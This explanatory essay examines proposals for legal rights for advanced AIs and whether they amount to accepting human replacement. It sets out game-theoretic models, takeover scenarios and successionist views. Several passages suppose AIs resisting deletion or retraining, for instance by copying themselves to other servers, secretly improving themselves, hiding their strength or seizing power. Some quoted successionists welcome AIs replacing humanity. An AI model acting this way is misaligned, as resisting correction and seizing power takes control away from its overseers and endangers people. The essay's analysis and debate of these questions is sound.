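# Does legal equality for superintelligent AIs amount to accepting human replacement?

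## What do the proposals ask for, and what would count as human replacement?

Legal equality for AI would mean that sufficiently advanced AI systems hold rights in their own name and live under the same law as humans, as members of society rather than property. Several lawyers, philosophers and technologists have proposed versions of it since 2024. Most argue that shared law keeps people safe, because an AI that can earn, own and sue has a reason to stay peaceful even if it is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers or humanity at large do not share. Critics answer that equal rights would have unequal effects once AIs are superintelligent, meaning far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They argue that such AIs would soon hold most of the wealth and make most of the decisions, so accepting shared law means giving them control of the world. In the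 comments on the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, suggested that gradually sharing control of the future with AIs might be less undesirable than it first seems. Another commenter asked whether this was "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over".

### Legal personhood

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies are an everyday example. When a bakery incorporates, the company itself owns the ovens, signs the lease and pays damages if a customer falls ill. The lease still binds the company even if all its shareholders sell their shares. Legislators gave companies this status because it made trade and liability simpler, not because anyone thought companies had feelings.

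Simon Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, distinguishes natural persons, who have legal personhood simply because they are human, from juridical persons, the non-human entities to which a state has granted it. Nearly all juridical persons are groups of people, such as companies, churches and governments, but some countries have extended the status further. India treats certain temples as legal persons, New Zealand does the same for a river, and Ecuador recognises its whole ecosystem. Chesterman sorts the reasons for granting personhood into instrumental ones, based on its usefulness, and inherent ones, based on the entity's moral worth. Proponents of AI rights use both. A legislature that grants AIs rights for instrumental reasons can reduce those rights when they stop serving people, but if it grants them because AIs deserve them, reducing them would be unjust.

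Chesterman thinks the comparison with companies fails. People can trace a company's decisions to its managers and shareholders, but even an AI's makers may not understand its behaviour, and they could blame the AI to avoid responsibility. The manufacturer of a self-driving car could argue that the car, as a legal person, should pay for an accident, but that would achieve nothing if the car owned nothing. Software already makes contracts for its users without being a legal person. He concludes that most legal systems could recognise AIs as persons, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. The proposals below partly avoid the objection about the car, since their AIs would own property and could pay.

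Private-law rights are the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Political rights include voting, standing for office and funding campaigns. A legal person can have the first set without the second. US courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and immigrants, but federal law bars non-citizens from voting in federal elections. An AI could likewise own a factory but have no vote on how the surrounding town is run.

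### The proposals, from least to most

The most modest scheme comes from Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) proposes letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are suits for compensation over harm. Contract is the central right, and the others support it. Without property rights, a government or a private owner could confiscate whatever an AI earned. Without tort claims, people could lawfully destroy an AI that refused their terms, so their offers would amount to threats. Salib and Goldstein add due process in civil suits and leave many details open. For example, an AI that is very good at taking precautions may not need the right to sue for negligence, and it is unclear what a claim for emotional distress would mean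 for an AI without emotions.

They also name rights that AIs should not have. An AI with a right to improve itself could upset the balance of power so quickly that humans could no longer credibly promise to respect its other rights. A right to privacy would let AIs develop abilities in secret, and parties who misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight. A right to reproduce would let AIs, which can be copied and pasted, outnumber humans by orders of magnitude.

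Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. If politics mostly moves money between groups, humans would lose whatever AIs gained by voting, and letting AIs vote would do little for peace. If votes protect other rights, a later government might tax away the earnings of AIs that can't vote. But governments seldom do this to foreign companies, because it would end the trade that made those companies welcome.

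The rights in this scheme also come with duties. Lawmakers could forbid AIs to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. They could also require AIs to log their computing use and share copies of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An AI under these rules would be more like a closely supervised company than a citizen.

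Salib and Goldstein write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whether or not those systems are conscious. Salib spoke of "post-AGI AIs" in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the AI-risk podcast AXRP. The article sorts AIs by power. Humans can control a low-power AI indefinitely, so rights for it change little. A high-power AI has almost nothing to lose in a fight with humans or nothing to gain from trading with them, so rights do not restrain it ("We are dead either way"). Rights make a difference for moderate-power AIs, which threaten people but have something to lose and something to gain. Salib and Goldstein want the rights in place by the time the first such AI arrives. Since probably nobody will know exactly when that is, they would rather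 grant rights too early than too late.

Guive Assadi, the chief of staff at Mechanize, asks for somewhat more. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he proposed that AIs should have the right to earn wages, refuse tasks and hold any kind of property a human may hold, including shares, land and bonds. He limited these rights to AIs whose goals persist from one context to the next, and excluded the AIs available at the time, such as Claude 4.5 Opus.

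The larger difference from Salib and Goldstein is in what humans do. The economy they propose depends, at least in the long run, on AIs still wanting to hire people, for instance to maintain data centres. Under Assadi's proposal, humans may do no work at all and live as "pure rentiers" on the returns from land and companies, including the companies that make AIs, but they could not own the AIs themselves. He compares this to the end of slavery, after which people went on owning other things.

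Barnett (2025), in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, goes further and asks that AIs have a say over the future. He argues that protecting AIs from abuse is not enough, because society protects children from abuse and still denies them most freedoms. In the long term, he thinks, AIs able to pursue long-term plans of their own should have the autonomy and liberty of human adults, and the material a mind runs on should not decide who gets "a share in shaping the future". He wants legislators to extend freedoms step by step, since people lack the experience with AIs that they have with teenagers, and to restrict AIs that prove dangerous. His aim is whatever mix of freedoms and limits best serves humans and AIs together. Barnett does not say whether the mix includes the vote, but he foresees humans losing much of their share of decision-making authority.

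Will Ratoff, a philosopher at Trinity College Dublin, does include the vote. In The Irish Times' *Meet the philosopher who thinks AI ought to have the same moral rights...* (2025), he argued that an AI with the cognitive powers of an adult human should be free to run its own life, copy itself, vote and stand for elected office, and that switching it off for good without its consent would be equivalent to murder. He makes these claims only "all else being equal", and accepts that the danger to people from self-copying AIs might justify a ban on copying. Ratoff therefore starts from a permission that the common good may override, whereas Salib and Goldstein start from a prohibition.

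Ratoff discusses a hypothetical AI that is our cognitive equal. He does not discuss one that far surpasses us, but his argument ties moral standing to cognitive powers, so there is no obvious reason to grant a more capable AI less standing. Barnett expects AIs whose wisdom and planning may exceed ours, and Assadi expects AIs to do all the economy's work. Salib and Goldstein admit that their scheme fails for AIs above some level of power. In their account, intelligence alone does not put an AI above that level, as long as the AI is still short of some resource that humans do not use up. The phrase "legal equality for superintelligent AIs" therefore fits Barnett's proposal best. It overstates the equality in Salib and Goldstein's proposal, under which AIs would need permission to have offspring.

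### Five outcomes

The possible results run from partnership to extinction, and at each step humans can arrive willingly or under duress.

| Step | Outcome | A voluntary route | A forced route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared power | Humans and AIs both have a real say | Legislatures admit AIs to law and government by consent | AIs win a share of government by threats |
| 2. Lost dominance | Humans hold a small part of the world's wealth and influence but keep their rights and live well | AIs out-earn humans in lawful trade | AIs seize most assets and leave humans a comfortable remainder |
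| 3. Comfort without control | Humans live well but decide nothing that matters | Voters hand government to AIs that do it better | AIs stage a coup and then provide for the population |
| 4. Dwindling or transformation | Few humans remain, or their descendants have become something else | People have fewer children, or move their minds onto computers | AIs restrict births or make people change |
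| 5. Extinction | No humans remain and AIs carry on | The last generations choose to have no successors | AIs kill humans or take what they need to live |

The steps measure how much of the world humans still direct and inhabit, not how good that world is. A forced version of step 2 could easily be worse than a chosen version of step 3. If AIs go on to oppress the people they have deposed, those people will have lost control by force and won't live in comfort either.

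Many real transitions would fall between the two routes. Barnett compares humans to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, whose class lost its dominance over a century or two while many of its members prospered. For the most part nobody robbed them, but the change happened without their permission. Such drift could happen at every step except perhaps the last, and even extinction could come about this way if each generation were a little smaller than the one before.

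Barnett's term "peaceful disempowerment" means a decline in human dominance without major violence or destruction. It excludes worlds where AIs heat the atmosphere until humans die, or steal humanity's wealth and leave people impoverished. He is describing step 2, reached without force, but parts of his essay fit other steps. Humans and AIs "share power", which sounds like step 1. Human influence may fall "eventually to a very low level", which is close to step 3. Some people may adapt by uploading their minds and upgrading their cognition, which is step 4 if one thinks an uploaded person is no longer human. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, said in the episode with Assadi that he would count a digital emulation of a human as a human, so for him a world full of emulations might still be a human world.

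### What "disempowerment" means

Writers on AI risk often use "disempowerment" for anything from step 2 to step 5. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) separates three meanings. Domination is illegitimate power over someone. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a flourishing life, one with food, shelter, company and some meaning. Disenfranchisement happens to humanity as a species, when humans lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales writes about AIs that actively seize power and have no concern for human flourishing, but his distinctions apply equally well to a lawful transition.

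Of these, domination is the hardest to attribute to the coexistence proposals. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach gives orders to players who have agreed to take them. An AI that pays people to work also gets them to do things they would not otherwise do. On one view, this is not domination if the workers benefit. Bales takes the stricter view that it is domination when the AI uses its power for its own ends, although one must weigh the harm against the benefits. By that standard, many human employers dominate their staff, so a critic who says that shared law ends in replacement must mean something more than domination in this sense.

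Disenfranchisement comes closer. Bales imagines a future in which humans keep control of most of Earth's resources while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People could lead good lives and govern their own planet, but they would have no say over the broad course of civilisation. They would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether this is step 2 or step 3 depends on whether the affairs of one planet still count as something that matters. Bales notes that some would refuse to call it disempowerment, and he finds it hard to separate whether the word applies from whether the outcome is bad.

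He also considers a single society in which humans and AIs live together and AIs have most of the control, which is close to what Barnett describes. Bales allows that this arrangement might be just if the AIs had moral status and owed their greater influence to their numbers. It would not follow that people should find it desirable while they are still deciding whether to create such AIs. A person could thus support equal law for AIs that already exist but oppose creating them, so supporting equal law does not necessarily mean accepting replacement.

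The word "disempowerment", if left vague, can cover very different outcomes. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. In Chris Leong's 2024 forum thread on the paper, Barnett objected that Dung's definition covered two very different worlds. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income, but they live well and are treated well. In the other, AIs keep humans in perpetual poverty and oppression. Barnett called the first acceptable and more or less the default outcome of AI, and thought the second much worse and less likely. Dung conceded that he could have been clearer and said that he mainly meant oppression or extinction, though he regarded both worlds as significant.

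"Replacement" also has a range of meanings. In its fullest sense, AIs take humanity's place as the beings who inhabit and direct the future, and humans are extinct or marginal. Extinction fully meets this definition. A dwindled humanity nearly does, while a transformed one does only if its descendants no longer count as ours. At step 3, humans still inhabit the world but no longer direct it, which critics who care most about who decides will already call replacement. At step 2, the word fits only if "marginal" can describe people with full rights, money and a minority share of influence, or if we expect that share to keep shrinking.

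Barnett and a critic could therefore agree on the whole forecast, including the 1% of income, and still disagree about whether AIs had replaced anyone. Evidence about what AIs will do cannot settle that disagreement, but it can help settle their other one, about whether a humanity that reached step 2 by lawful trade would stay there.

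## How is legal equality supposed to protect people?

Salib and Goldstein defend AI rights as a way of keeping humans alive. Their argument concerns moderately powerful AIs that plan ahead and have goals people don't share, and it does not require those AIs to be friendly or to deserve rights. If the argument works, anyone who wants humanity to survive has a selfish reason to give such AIs legal rights.

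### Why both sides attack under today's law

The model has two players, humans and AIs. Treating all humans as one player is a simplification borrowed from the study of war, where theorists do the same with whole countries. Grouping the AIs this way may not be a simplification, since a million copies of one system with identical goals could act together.

Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a successor's would overlap by 80%, the successor is worth much more to the company, so the company will want to delete or retrain the first AI. Either way, the AI would achieve almost nothing it wants, which gives it a reason to resist. If it does resist, for instance by copying itself to another server, the police and courts will side with the company. The AI therefore has reason to treat everyone as its opponent. The company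 gets all the benefit of replacing the AI but bears only part of the risk, which falls on everyone.

Each player can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans for good from pursuing their own goals. Half measures make little sense, because the victim would regroup. An AI that killed one chief executive to prevent its own shutdown would still face everybody else. Salib and Goldstein give the four outcomes these values, with the AIs' payoff first:

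| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and because the table is symmetrical, the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if both had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome that neither side can improve on by changing its own move alone.

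Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. That order assumes that the winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, that it destroys more when both sides attack, and that striking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit. In an assurance game, for example, each side would prefer peace as long as it trusted the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it also makes war close to certain before anyone has granted any rights, which affects how risky the rights look later.

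Threats of punishment don't help in this game. An AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

A law against needlessly deleting or reprogramming AIs seems the obvious remedy, though companies could still make an AI work around the clock. Salib and Goldstein model such a law by moving some value from humans to AIs when the AIs submit. Without the law, submissive AIs get 0 and humans get 5,000. With it, the AIs get 1,500 and humans get 3,500. AIs that expect exploitation now do better by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000), and humans do better by exploiting them (3,500) than by leaving them alone (3,000), so the law prevents war on these numbers.

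This peace is easily upset. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the law would work. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, and would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. The peace also requires humans to keep exploiting AIs. If people grew kinder and let AIs do as they liked, the AIs would get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by staying peaceful.

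AIs would have little reason to trust such a law. Every protection requires humans to give something up, so a later legislature would have a motive to repeal it. The motive would be strongest if AIs were growing more powerful and people thought they had a last chance to defeat them. AIs that foresaw the repeal would face the same incentives as if the law had never passed.

### Many small trades

Contracts differ because both parties gain from them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who could pay her 3. If they trade, each ends up with 3. Without courts, the buyer would do best to take the goods and keep his money. The seller would foresee this, so they wouldn't trade. If she can sue, cheating leaves him with only 2, so he pays.

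Humans and AIs can't make an enforceable contract not to destroy each other, because no courts would be left after a breach. They can make ordinary bargains, though, because the courts would still be there if one side cheated. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers, which it could spend on whatever misaligned project it cares about. Unlike an all-out war, trade can also happen more than once.

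Each honoured bargain gives each side 3, which is tiny next to the 5,000 from a successful attack. But 1,667 bargains give each side 5,001. Players who expect to trade at least that often therefore face a different table:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and say that including it would generally just require more bargains. That is true only if the players are patient enough. Suppose each bargain carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that trade will end for good, perhaps because a new government withdraws the rights. An AI can then expect about 1,000 bargains with a total payoff of 3,000, which is less than it would get by attacking. For trade to be the better choice on these payoffs, the chance of a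 breakdown has to stay below 0.06% per bargain. The numbers are only illustrative, and later bargains might be worth more in a growing economy, but trade still restrains only AIs that expect it to continue.

War also remains possible in the new game, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Mutual war and mutual trade are therefore both equilibria, which Salib and Goldstein call a stag hunt, or assurance game. A statute granting rights would help by showing AIs which outcome people intend. The signal would be more convincing if legislators sent it early, while humans could still force weaker AIs to work for nothing.

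In episode 44 of AXRP, Filan asked Salib whether reputation could serve the same purpose without new laws, as it does for most small purchases. Salib replied that reputation works best in close communities where people deal with each other repeatedly, and that much of its effect depends on the law. An AI's owner could still lawfully take its earnings, however good the AI's reputation.

There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. In the Indian cities, though, both communities had something to sell, and it is unclear whether humans will always have something to sell to AIs.

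### Will AIs still need human workers?

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights stop protecting people once humans have nothing to offer. AIs might buy land, power stations or computers from people, but only until the AIs own all they want. After that, people have only their labour to sell.

Humans may stay better than AIs at some tasks for a while. Salib and Goldstein give the example of physical work such as folding laundry, citing robots from 2022 and 2024. They don't expect this advantage to last very long, and they already treat AIs as better at digital work. In January 2026, Assadi could still write in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs weren't ready to replace even junior software developers. In late 2026, AIs often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading labs. Anyone who relies on humans staying better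 at a particular job will probably be wrong fairly soon.

The stronger argument relies on comparative advantage, which does not require humans to be better than AIs at anything. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Although Alice is faster, she hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible might likewise pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, because this would free its resources for finding primes.

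Alice is short of time, so she hires Betty. An AI can copy itself, so it won't lack time. It will more probably be short of computer chips or energy. If chips are scarce, humans are useful because they don't need AI chips to live. But if energy is scarce, humans compete with the AI for it, because growing food and heating homes use power that the AI could use more productively. Salib and Goldstein say that the AI would then have an incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

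More automation does not by itself weaken this argument, since Alice hires Betty even though Alice is faster. Evidence that energy, rather than chips, limits what AIs can do would weaken it. Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful AI short of energy would build fusion reactors and then be short of chips again. But an AI that could do that could probably also build more chip factories, and would then run short of energy again. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a living wage, because an AI could gain from hiring someone at a wage too low to cover the worker's food and heating. Salib and Goldstein say only that such trade could last a very long time, and their argument does not set a date when it would end.

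### Property as a rule that AIs would not want to break

Assadi's argument does not rely on human labour. He begins with Alaska, where property is worth roughly $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could take it, since they have enough votes to strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment and would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they refrain partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because they fear what would follow. Everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so the thieves would find less to buy with what they had stolen.

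His main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. He told Filan in episode 48 of AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was recovering from one war and fighting another, which must explain part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from the peasants who grew the food, so the episode is better evidence about the effects of robbing people who produce things than of robbing people who only collect rent.

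In Assadi's account, property solves a coordination problem. Owners need a rule about who keeps what, and each follows it because the others do. They don't have to like each other, be equally strong or trade directly. He doesn't think respect for property is a human instinct, since hunter-gatherers made skilled hunters share their kills and sometimes murdered those who refused. AIs could therefore respect property for the same practical reasons that people do. An AI that owned shares and land under the same law as humans would put its own holdings at risk by seizing human property. Even a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips, might get more of them by working, investing and buying than by risking a revolution.

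AIs could replace the existing rule with one under which a single AI owns everything, only AIs that are superhumanly good at coordination own anything, or all AIs own things but humans don't. Assadi's argument fails if AIs would gain more than they lost by switching to one of these rules. It therefore depends on there being many AIs, on progress being gradual and on AIs being imperfect at coordinating.

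An AI that quickly got far ahead of everyone else would have nobody to fear. That might happen through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software and the improved AIs do it faster still. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. He thinks it about 50% likely that *r* has recently been above 1. But during an explosion AIs would have no time to build many more chips and would have to generate all their own training data, so at the start of 2026 he put the chance of one at 5–10%. AIs now do a growing share of the research at leading labs, which is how such an explosion would begin, but this doesn't show whether *r* is above 1.

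Without an intelligence explosion, Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually, because their skills are uneven. The AIs he describes could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. They would need human partners for a while and would acquire property under human law. By the time they no longer needed people, he argues, they would be stuck with that law.

He also doubts that AIs could act as a single group. Even rational parties fail to cooperate when each has reason to hide its strength, or when none can commit to what it will do later. AIs might show each other their inner workings, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. Even if AIs were better at coordinating than humans, they wouldn't necessarily steal from them. Amazon uses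 corporate structures that a man selling ice cream on the beach might never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream. However, a state stronger than Amazon protects the man, and humans might have no similar protection from AIs.

Assadi doubts that AIs would impose a rule that only they may own things, because he sees no reason why the world should divide into humans and AIs rather than into coalitions that include both. He thinks denying AIs rights would encourage that division, and points out that slave revolts have led to massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804.

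The historical record only partly supports Assadi's argument. He concedes that British settlers completely destroyed native society in Tasmania, which he attributes to an enormous technological gap and the lack of any shared legal system. The Cherokee are a harder case for him. They had made treaties with the US government, taken up modern farming and adopted a similar system of government, but Andrew Jackson's administration still took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi argues that this was irrational because it made other tribes distrust American offers and worsened the wars that followed. But if he is right, the US government's self-interest did not protect the Cherokee, because Jackson misjudged or ignored it.

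Assadi also describes Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan, under which the tribes would farm more intensively and part with most of their land in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". He thinks the plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. By his account, a strong neighbour acting out of self-interest can stop short of taking everything and still take most of it.

### Could AIs rob only the idle?

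Filan accepted that robbing productive people reduces output, but asked why this should protect people who produce nothing. Property rights are useful because they encourage owners to work and invest. If humans do no useful work in 2100, AIs could take their land and shares without losing any output. The AIs that still worked would have no reason to fear the same treatment, since anyone can tell which owners contribute and which don't.

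Assadi replied that today's productive AIs will not always be productive. He imagined three kinds of AI, A, B and C, with C the most capable. The A AIs do useful work now, but one day better AIs will make them obsolete, and they will have only their savings, like the humans. If AIs have by then accepted robbing those who are no longer useful, the A AIs will lose everything, so they have a reason to defend human property while they are still working.

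Filan thought it plausible that progress would keep making older AIs obsolete, but suggested that AIs might avoid this by continually upgrading themselves. Assadi said that humans might then do the same. Filan thought this would be harder for humans, because nobody designed the brain for upgrades.

Filan then supposed that the best possible AIs did 60% of the work, weaker AIs did 40% and humans did none. The best AIs could not become obsolete, so they had no need to fear the precedent. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs would fear it, and might respond with something like a general strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the best AIs could then kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers, a temptation that human conquerors don't have. Assadi suggested that the weaker AIs could destroy their own data centres first, so that there was nothing to steal.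 He added that small, cheap AIs may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, so if the best AIs killed them, they would only have to build more.

By this point, human safety depends on the weaker AIs being able to make such threats and the stronger ones believing them. Both are possible, but neither follows from property being generally useful.

Filan also noted that humans don't stop killing pigs for fear of setting a bad example, even though they may soon live alongside AIs far smarter than themselves. Assadi replied that animals don't respect any rule against killing, so killing them doesn't break a shared rule. He also said that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas every AI will know that more capable AIs are coming. The second reply is more convincing, but Filan pointed out that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian either.

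Assadi also argues that if AIs own their wages, a company can recover the cost of building one only if the AI chooses to pay it back, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to align their AIs. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, take the degree of misalignment as given. Filan objected that a company able to make an AI hand over its wages could make it do anything else too, so people would not need AIs to have property rights to be safe. Assadi agreed that this would be true if alignment were certain to last, but he expects AIs' values to drift over successive generations and wants the law in place before that happens. If alignment turns out to be hard from the beginning, companies would lose money on their AIs and stop building them, so the proposal would work as a pause.

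When Filan asked how much risk would remain, Assadi put the chance of an outcome like extinction or human slavery at 5–10% with property rights, and perhaps twice that without them. He attributed much of the remaining risk to the possibility of a single AI that grows so quickly that it needs nobody else. He gave no calculation for these figures, and his employer sells training environments to leading AI labs.

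### When rights would raise the danger

Rights could also help to create such an AI. Salib and Goldstein say that granting rights would increase the risk to humans if the AI has moderate power when it receives them, can use them to become meaningfully stronger, and grows so strong that it no longer fears a war with humans or benefits from trading with them. This AI would trade peacefully at first, spend its earnings on computing power, research or weapons, and attack once it could win at almost no cost. Without rights, it would attack earlier, while humans still had some chance of winning. If they won, they might decide not to build another.

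Salib and Goldstein think that rights are much more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. In their model, a moderately powerful AI attacks if it has no rights, so granting rights cannot make war more likely. At worst, rights delay the war and make it more destructive. But this conclusion depends on their choice to model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks people could control such AIs for decades without granting them rights would expect no war without rights, and would see granting them as the danger.

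An AI's growing strength can matter even if it never becomes invincible. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both would accept any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from fighting and humans 8%. Both sides would still gain from peace, but humans might have to accept little more than 8%, so they could lose most of their influence without anyone breaking a law.

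Salib and Goldstein propose stopping AIs from growing that strong. The duties they would attach to the rights, such as the ban on unsupervised self-improvement, work only because AIs with property have something to lose. Ordinary damages would be too small, since an AI that secretly improves itself may not have hurt anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would instead base the penalty on how much closer the offence brought the AI to being ungovernable. They would also have humans make sure that AIs would lose a lot in a war. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would help, as would an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would probably hurt AIs much more than people.

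Salib and Goldstein expect that humans would unite and withdraw AIs' rights if AIs did something terrifying, such as trying and failing to take over. But an AI using its rights to become invincible would have strong reason not to frighten anyone until it could win, and most of its purchases until then might look like ordinary business.

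## What exactly do critics accuse the proponents of?

Everyone whose proposal appears above expects at least some humans to go on living beside AIs. Successionists, by contrast, believe that it would be good for AIs to replace humanity, or that people should welcome this because it is inevitable. Critics often treat the coexistence proposals as a politer version of successionism.

### People who welcome replacement

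Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in 1988 that our genes had "finally outsmarted themselves" by creating the AIs that would take over from us. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he called these AIs "the children of our minds" and thought people should welcome them.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns by trial, error and reward. Truthdig quotes him as believing that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it, although AIs may "displace us from existence". In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton wrote that people should embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

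Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Sigal Samuel attended his symposium on the idea in New York in September 2025 and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that humanity carries consciousness like a torch, and asked whether AIs might carry it much further. Robert Wright interviewed him for the NonZero Newsletter (2026), and they discussed which kinds of succession to avoid.

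According to Samuel, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk disagreed that people should let digital minds take over. This account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than the public statements of Moravec, Sutton and Faggella.

Successionists judge a future by the minds it contains and what those minds can experience or achieve. On this view, the end of humanity may be worth accepting if AIs would do better by that measure. Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, since AIs trained on human writing would carry on the human spirit. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, start with the survival of people.

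Sutton's views are harder to separate from the coexistence proposals. He has argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, and that AIs held to an inferior status might eventually assert their place as our "successors", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In his abstract he recommends "decentralized cooperation" over centralised control based on fear. Both ideas would fit easily into a coexistence proposal, but Sutton also believes in succession, so a critic who has read him has some reason to wonder whether other people who talk about freedom for AIs do too.

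### Four separate charges

Critics who say that coexistence proponents have accepted human replacement could mean that the proponents want it, that the arrangement they propose would cause it, that their moral premises justify it, or that their talk of partnership and rights makes it acceptable to people who would reject it if it were called replacement. Any of these charges can be true without the others. For example, a lawyer who dreads replacement might draft a law that brings it about. The charges also require different evidence, since proponents' writings and actions can show what they want, but judging what a law would cause requires a forecast.

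Some people plainly do want humans to be replaced. Besides Faggella's circle, Samuel's subjects include Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. At the symposium, she saw staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself", but doesn't name anyone. Its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The declaration also opposes AI personhood, but doesn't suggest that supporters of personhood belong to the fringe.

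Jan Kulveit, an AI-safety researcher, includes a coexistence proponent, Barnett, among his examples of successionist material in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He quotes a sentence in which Barnett and the two other founders of Mechanize wrote that the only real choice is whether "to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to start it. Kulveit and Barnett have since argued about what Barnett wants.

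Josh Harlan argues in The Hill's *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025) that legal rights for AIs would lead to human replacement. He thinks the real threat is that AIs will "quietly accumulate legal rights" to property, contracts and financial assets until they become an economic force that humans can't easily challenge. This doesn't require anyone to want replacement, or any AI to escape human control. Harlan's example is Uber, whose drivers take instructions from dispatching software and are easy to replace. But Uber's software already directs people's work without owning anything or having legal rights, so the example is little evidence of what would change if AIs could own property.

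Mark Brakel works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears companies with no human behind them that lobby politicians and sue people. Brakel adds that AIs with a right to free speech could flood public debate at almost no cost and sue anyone who tried to stop them. Max Tegmark, the institute's chairman, has said that granting rights to robots would be the dumbest thing humans had ever done, "and probably the last".

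The charge about moral premises is that coexistence proponents share some of the successionists' reasoning and so have no good reason to reject the successionists' conclusion, even if they do reject it or have never drawn it. Verdon has written that his movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", the material that human minds run on, and Barnett doesn't think this material should matter either. Successionists go on to argue that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it would then be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us".

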